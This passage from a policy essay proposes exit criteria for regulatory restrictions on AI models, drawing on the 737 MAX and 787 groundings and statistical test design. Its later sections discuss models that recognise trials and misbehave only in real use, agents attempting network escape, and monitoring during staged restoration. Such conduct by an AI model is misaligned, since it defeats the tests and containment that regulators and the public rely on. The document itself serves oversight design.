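China and several other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, the day that evidence from the wreckage and new satellite tracking data revealed similarities between the two flights. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's order, cited only "the possibility of a shared cause". The order had no end date and would last until the head of the FAA decided that the ban was no longer necessary to deal with an emergency. Boeing could still make flights without passengers for testing and repairs, which let it gather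 the evidence it needed to end the ban.

The shared cause was software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer pull it up. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too far, and leave the pilots enough control to recover.

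The FAA's review went beyond the causes of the crashes. It found a very unlikely computer fault that had played no part in either accident, and Boeing found wiring that didn't meet the separation rules. Boeing had to fix both.

The FAA lifted the ban on the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, while Ethiopia's investigation was still open. Its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) ended the ban that day for new aircraft built to the corrected design, and two days later for the existing American fleet, when a directive requiring changes to each aircraft took effect. Airlines also had to test each aircraft's sensors and retrain their pilots. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency kept the power to certify every newly built 737 MAX itself, after inspecting it in person.

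### The Boeing 787

In January 2013 lithium-ion batteries failed on two 787s within nine days, causing a fire on a parked aircraft in Boston and forcing an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s on the day of the second failure. International Airport Review's *FAA statement* (2013) records that airlines had to demonstrate that the batteries were safe before flying the planes again.

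The order required airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action, using a method approved by an FAA manager, but no approved method existed yet. A columnist for the aviation news service AIN agreed with the grounding but called the wording "a marvel of government gobbledygook". The criticism is fair, because the airlines knew who had to approve their method but not what would be approved.

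The FAA approved a plan for fixing the battery in March and the finished changes in April. When it ended the grounding with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), it acknowledged that neither American nor Japanese investigators had yet determined why the batteries failed. It therefore required Boeing to make a cell less likely to fail, make a failure less likely to spread to other cells, and enclose the battery in a sealed steel box that vented smoke outside and would protect the aircraft whatever had started the fire.

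Flights resumed on 27 April 2013. Japan's investigation ended in September 2014 without finding a definitive cause, according to AIN (2014). Two months later the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell. If the FAA had waited for the investigators, the 787 would have stayed grounded for well over a year longer. In January 2014 a cell in a modified battery failed on a parked 787 near Tokyo, but the damage did not spread to the other cells.

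### A nuclear restart

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a similar approach at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. According to a later order (NRC, 2004), the NRC's letter of 13 March 2002 recorded the operator's agreement not to restart the plant without the NRC's approval, and listed work the operator had to complete first. A special panel then drew up a restart checklist.

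The NRC lifted the restriction on 8 March 2004, after the panel concluded that the operator had resolved every item. The panel also recommended an NRC order requiring independent assessments of operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture every year for five years. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and checked the assessors' credentials.

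An AI regulator could copy both steps. A developer might agree in writing not to resume a type of test without the regulator's consent, and milder checks could continue after testing resumes. Five years would be too long for an interim condition, though, so a regulator that wanted checks to last that long should impose them as a final remedy.

### What counts as proof for an AI model

Evidence that a developer has fixed a fault in an AI model has to be partly statistical, because the fault is a tendency that nobody can yet locate in the model's weights. Boeing, by contrast, could find the faulty logic in MCAS and rewrite it.

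If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean test at 95% confidence. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that confidence level, 300 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. A model that misbehaves in exactly 1% of runs would still pass such a test about one time in 20.

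| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100,000 real runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

The number of trials a regulator should require depends on how often the model will run and how much harm one failure could do. If a developer plans 10,000 runs and the regulator will accept at most one expected failure, the failure rate must be no higher than 0.01%, and showing this takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

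A rule that allows no failures can keep safe models off the market. A model that fails once in 30,000 runs fails a third as often as the regulator allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in 78,000 trials protects the public equally well and raises that model's chance of passing to about 74%, though the longer test costs more.

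The developer must also report every series of tests it starts. A model that fails 1% of runs has about a 63% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure at least once in 20 attempts, so a developer that reported only its best attempt could pass by repeating the test.

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. If 300 runs are ten repeats of each of 30 tasks, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, they count as only 30 tests and the limit rises to 10%. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared what they learned, so 300 agents working together may count as a single test.

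### Why test results may not last

The rule of three also assumes that the model can't tell a trial from real use. If the model recognises 90% of its trials and never misbehaves in those, only 30 of 300 clean trials are informative, and its failure rate in real use could be as high as 10%. If it recognises a share *r* of *n* trials, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *r*)), and if it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence. Nobody knows *r* exactly, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal it. A developer can partly address this by letting the model do real work on a closed network and counting its attempts to get out, because the model then has fewer clues that anyone is testing it.

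The 787 battery shows what can go wrong when test conditions differ from real use. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the manufacturer had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in service, and none had failed. Boeing used this record to estimate that a 787 battery cell would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. The analysis did not compare how the industrial and aircraft cells were used. Cells released gas or smoke twice in the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures so early would have been well under 1 in 10,000.

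The NTSB also found that the manufacturer had tested a battery that differed from the final design. A similar problem arises when a developer updates a model after testing it, because the earlier test results can't show whether the update was harmless. An exit criterion should therefore identify the tested version by its digital fingerprint, along with its instructions, filters and tools, and require new trials when any of these change. The regulator should also keep some of the trials secret.

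Repeating 30,000 trials after every small change would be expensive. The developer could run a shorter series and keep the tighter restrictions until monitored use supplies the missing evidence.

The layers of protection on the 787 suggest a way to rely less on the model's behaviour. A developer could train the model to attempt escape less often, and also block messages between agents and isolate the network. If the model tries to escape in fewer than 1% of runs and the network stops at least 99% of attempts, fewer than one run in 10,000 should end in an escape, provided that attempts are no more likely when the network is weak. This may not hold for an agent that looks for weaknesses, so testers should attack the network with the most capable agents available.

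### Returning in stages

Because every copy of a model has the same faults, a regulator gains little by clearing copies one at a time, as the FAA did with aircraft. It can instead restore permissions in order of danger:

1. The model works on a closed network, with saved web pages and no contact with other agents.
2. It can read a short list of live websites but cannot send them anything.
3. It can use accounts that have limited permissions, and an employee approves each risky action.
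4. It returns to normal use, with monitoring and no other conditions.

Each stage produces evidence for the next. If the model completes 3,000 monitored runs at one stage without trying to break the rules, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 0.1%, and it can move to the next stage. If it does try, it goes back a stage, even if the monitor stopped the attempt. The evidence doesn't transfer perfectly, since a model with live accounts has opportunities it lacked on a closed network.

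Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages, and Italy let ChatGPT return before OpenAI had built its age-verification system. Perez notes that existing AI laws almost entirely neglect this kind of reopening.

### Tightening, review and appeal

A regulator may need to tighten conditions either because the developer broke them or because they turned out to be too weak. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because new evidence linked the two crashes, without accusing any airline of ignoring the 2018 directive. Likewise, if an agent reaches the internet even though the developer followed every rule, the regulator should add restrictions without treating the developer as a wrongdoer. If the developer skipped a required check but nothing escaped, a financial penalty and closer inspection may be enough.

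The regulator can save time by writing the next restriction into the original order. For example, a second unauthorised connection could automatically stop all work with the model until a review. The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, which would be too slow a response to an AI agent.

New evidence can also justify new exit criteria. Before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, for example, the FAA required repairs to faults that had caused neither crash. Developers will complain that the regulator keeps changing the requirements. To prevent abuse, the regulator should add a criterion only when it has identified a specific hazard, and should give its reasons in writing.

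The regulator reconsiders a condition at a scheduled review in light of what it has learned, while someone outside the regulator decides on appeal whether the order was justified. Airlines had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX. US law also requires the FAA to begin a formal proceeding immediately after an emergency order, but the process for the 737 MAX was still slow. The FAA did not publish its proposed directive until August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding.

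AI inquiries can produce findings within weeks, so a monthly review would be reasonable. The developer should also be able to ask for a review when it has new test results. Conditions should stay in force during an appeal, because the danger is least understood in the early weeks. The appeal body would then have to decide within days, as the NTSB does when a pilot disputes an emergency suspension.

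### Four ways to end a condition

| Exit rule | When the condition ends | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | On a set day, whatever has happened | Everyone can plan for it | The developer waits and fixes nothing |
| Regulator's consent | When the regulator is satisfied | The decision can follow the evidence | The regulator delays, or gives in to pressure |
| Outside verification | When an independent evaluator confirms that the developer has met the criteria | Neither the developer nor the regulator judges its own work | Few evaluators are qualified, and some depend on the developer for access |
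| Automatic expiry unless renewed | On a set day, unless the regulator renews it with reasons | The regulator has to keep justifying it | A dangerous activity resumes because someone missed a deadline |

The Gulf drilling moratorium had a fixed end date, while the 737 MAX could return to service and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could restart only with their regulators' consent. British interim orders against doctors expire unless a court extends them.

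Automatic expiry combined with outside verification seems best for conditions that let a developer keep working. The developer can end the condition early by passing the outside tests, and a regulator that has lost interest can't leave it in place for years. If a full stop was imposed after an incident that could have killed people, lifting it because of a missed deadline is too dangerous. The deadline could instead trigger a hearing before a judge, with the stop continuing for a short, fixed period until the judge decides.

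### Who has to prove what

The regulator should bear the burden of proof when it imposes a condition, but the standard has to be low enough to meet in the first week. The FAA needed only credible evidence of a possible shared cause. The burden should then move to the developer, which controls the model, holds most of the evidence and profits from the restart.

A developer can't prove that a model will never fail. A regulator that demands such proof has imposed a permanent ban, so it must instead specify a failure rate and a test that a well-made model could pass. To extend a condition past its maximum length, the regulator should have to persuade a judge that the danger remains.

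Commercial pressure pushes toward lifting conditions sooner. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing that its timetable for returning the 737 MAX to service was unrealistic, and Boeing stopped building the aircraft the next month. The FAA also considered cost when it ended the 787 grounding. It cited the "significant economic burden" on airlines and skipped the usual public comment before the directive took effect.

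Several safeguards helped the FAA resist pressure over the 737 MAX. FAA staff made all the safety findings for the MCAS changes themselves, whereas FAA-approved Boeing employees had made some of the findings during the 787's original certification. A board of experts who had played no part in the MAX's original certification checked the proposed fixes, and foreign aviation authorities examined the same data and made their own decisions.

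An AI regulator could publish its exit criteria before testing begins, which would make it harder to relax them quietly as a release date approached. It could also ask a foreign body such as Britain's AI Security Institute to repeat some of the tests. Outsiders had no such chance to check the results before OpenAI's October restart.

The right of appeal should extend beyond the developer, which has no reason to challenge a condition that ends too soon. The law could let victims such as Hugging Face ask a court to review a decision to lift a condition, and require the regulator to publish its reasons a few days before the decision takes effect.
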